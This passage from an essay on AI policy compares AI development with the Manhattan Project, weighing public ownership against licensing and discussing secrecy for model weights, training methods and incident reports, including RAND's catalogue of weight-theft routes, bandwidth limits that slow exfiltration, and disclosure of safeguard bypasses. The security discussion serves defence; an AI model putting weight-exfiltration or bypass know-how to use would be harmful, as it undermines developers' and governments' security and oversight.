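| Sites | A few, fenced and government-owned | Large private data centres for training; users almost everywhere |
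| Organisations that matter most | One project and its contractors | A few leading developers |
| Bottleneck | Fissile material | Chips from very few makers |

The first two rows are the strongest arguments against public ownership. Unlike the wartime contractors, AI companies have many customers besides the government. When the Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, Anthropic fought the decision in court and kept selling to its other customers. A government that bought out the leading developers would have to compensate their owners. If it then withdrew their products from sale, it would also have to replace the revenue that helps fund development.

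The last two rows support control without ownership. A government that wants to know who is training the largest models has only a few companies to ask, and their data centres are hard to hide. It could license and inspect these companies without owning them, much as the United States licensed private reactors from 1954.

### Secrecy for weights

A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished system, whereas Soviet scientists still had to build reactors and factories to use what Fuchs gave them. The thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from hacking to bribing employees.

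A company can keep a model's weights secret and still sell its answers. The weights are also large, so limiting outgoing traffic can slow their theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 2.2 hours over a connection carrying 1 billion bits a second. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 million bits a second, the copy would take more than nine days, which gives guards time to notice. Answers to users need much less capacity because they are mostly text. The limit does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, nor does it prevent distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities through its answers.

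Rozenshtein warns that a rule keeping foreigners away from the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government, and make it hard for American companies to hire from abroad. The Manhattan Project also relied on foreign scientists, and accepted some risk of spies to get their help.

### Secrecy for training methods

Training methods are much harder to keep secret. Researchers take their knowledge of them to new jobs, and California, where many of the leading developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Many methods also appear in published papers. A government could try to classify the whole subject, as the Atomic Energy Act did for nuclear data, but thousands of people in many countries are already working on the same ideas. The NSA faced the same difficulty with cryptography.

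Even a method that a company does not publish can spread quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about the training method. Its secrecy gave it a head start of about four months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, and published both the weights and a description of its method. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models.

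### Secrecy for incident reports

Unlike weights and methods, reports of accidents and misuse may contain information that other developers need to avoid the same failure. There is good reason to withhold the exact steps of a technique for bypassing safeguards until the developer has fixed the problem, but much less reason to hide that the problem exists or how serious it is. Wartime secrecy may have kept staff at Oak Ridge from learning of a deadly hazard in their own plant.

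Because the facts behind the June order stayed private, customers and other developers had no good way to tell whether they faced the same danger. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later.

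Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun to draft a common scale for such findings. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could find it, and how easily they could turn it into an attack. Companies could publish a score without revealing the technique. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government quickly of serious cases. But companies that grade their own failures have a reason to be lenient, and none of the Accord's four promises requires them to report an incident to anyone outside. California's law is a reasonable compromise, since the state receives incident reports in confidence and publishes anonymous summaries.

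### How long a secret lead would last

Toby Ord argued in 2022, based on wartime espionage, that a country with a secret lead in a powerful technology should expect to lose it soon. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested its first bomb 49 months after the first American test. By recent estimates, the best open AI models are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

This supports Ord's conclusion, but for a different reason. Developers of open models seem to catch up mainly through their own research, published papers and distillation, so stolen secrets may matter less than they did in the 1940s. If so, better security alone would not lengthen the lead much.

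The figure of four months could also be too low. It compares models after their release, and a company may use a better one internally for months before releasing it. Open models may also look closer on standard tests than they are in difficult practical work. A secret government project that sold and published nothing would give its rivals less to learn from than today's companies do, so it might keep its lead for longer, though it would have no customers to help pay for it.

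Even a short lead leaves some room for caution. A developer four months ahead that gave government testers the full 30 days would use up about a quarter of its lead. It could not stop for a year to solve a safety problem and still expect to be ahead, unless its rivals stopped too.
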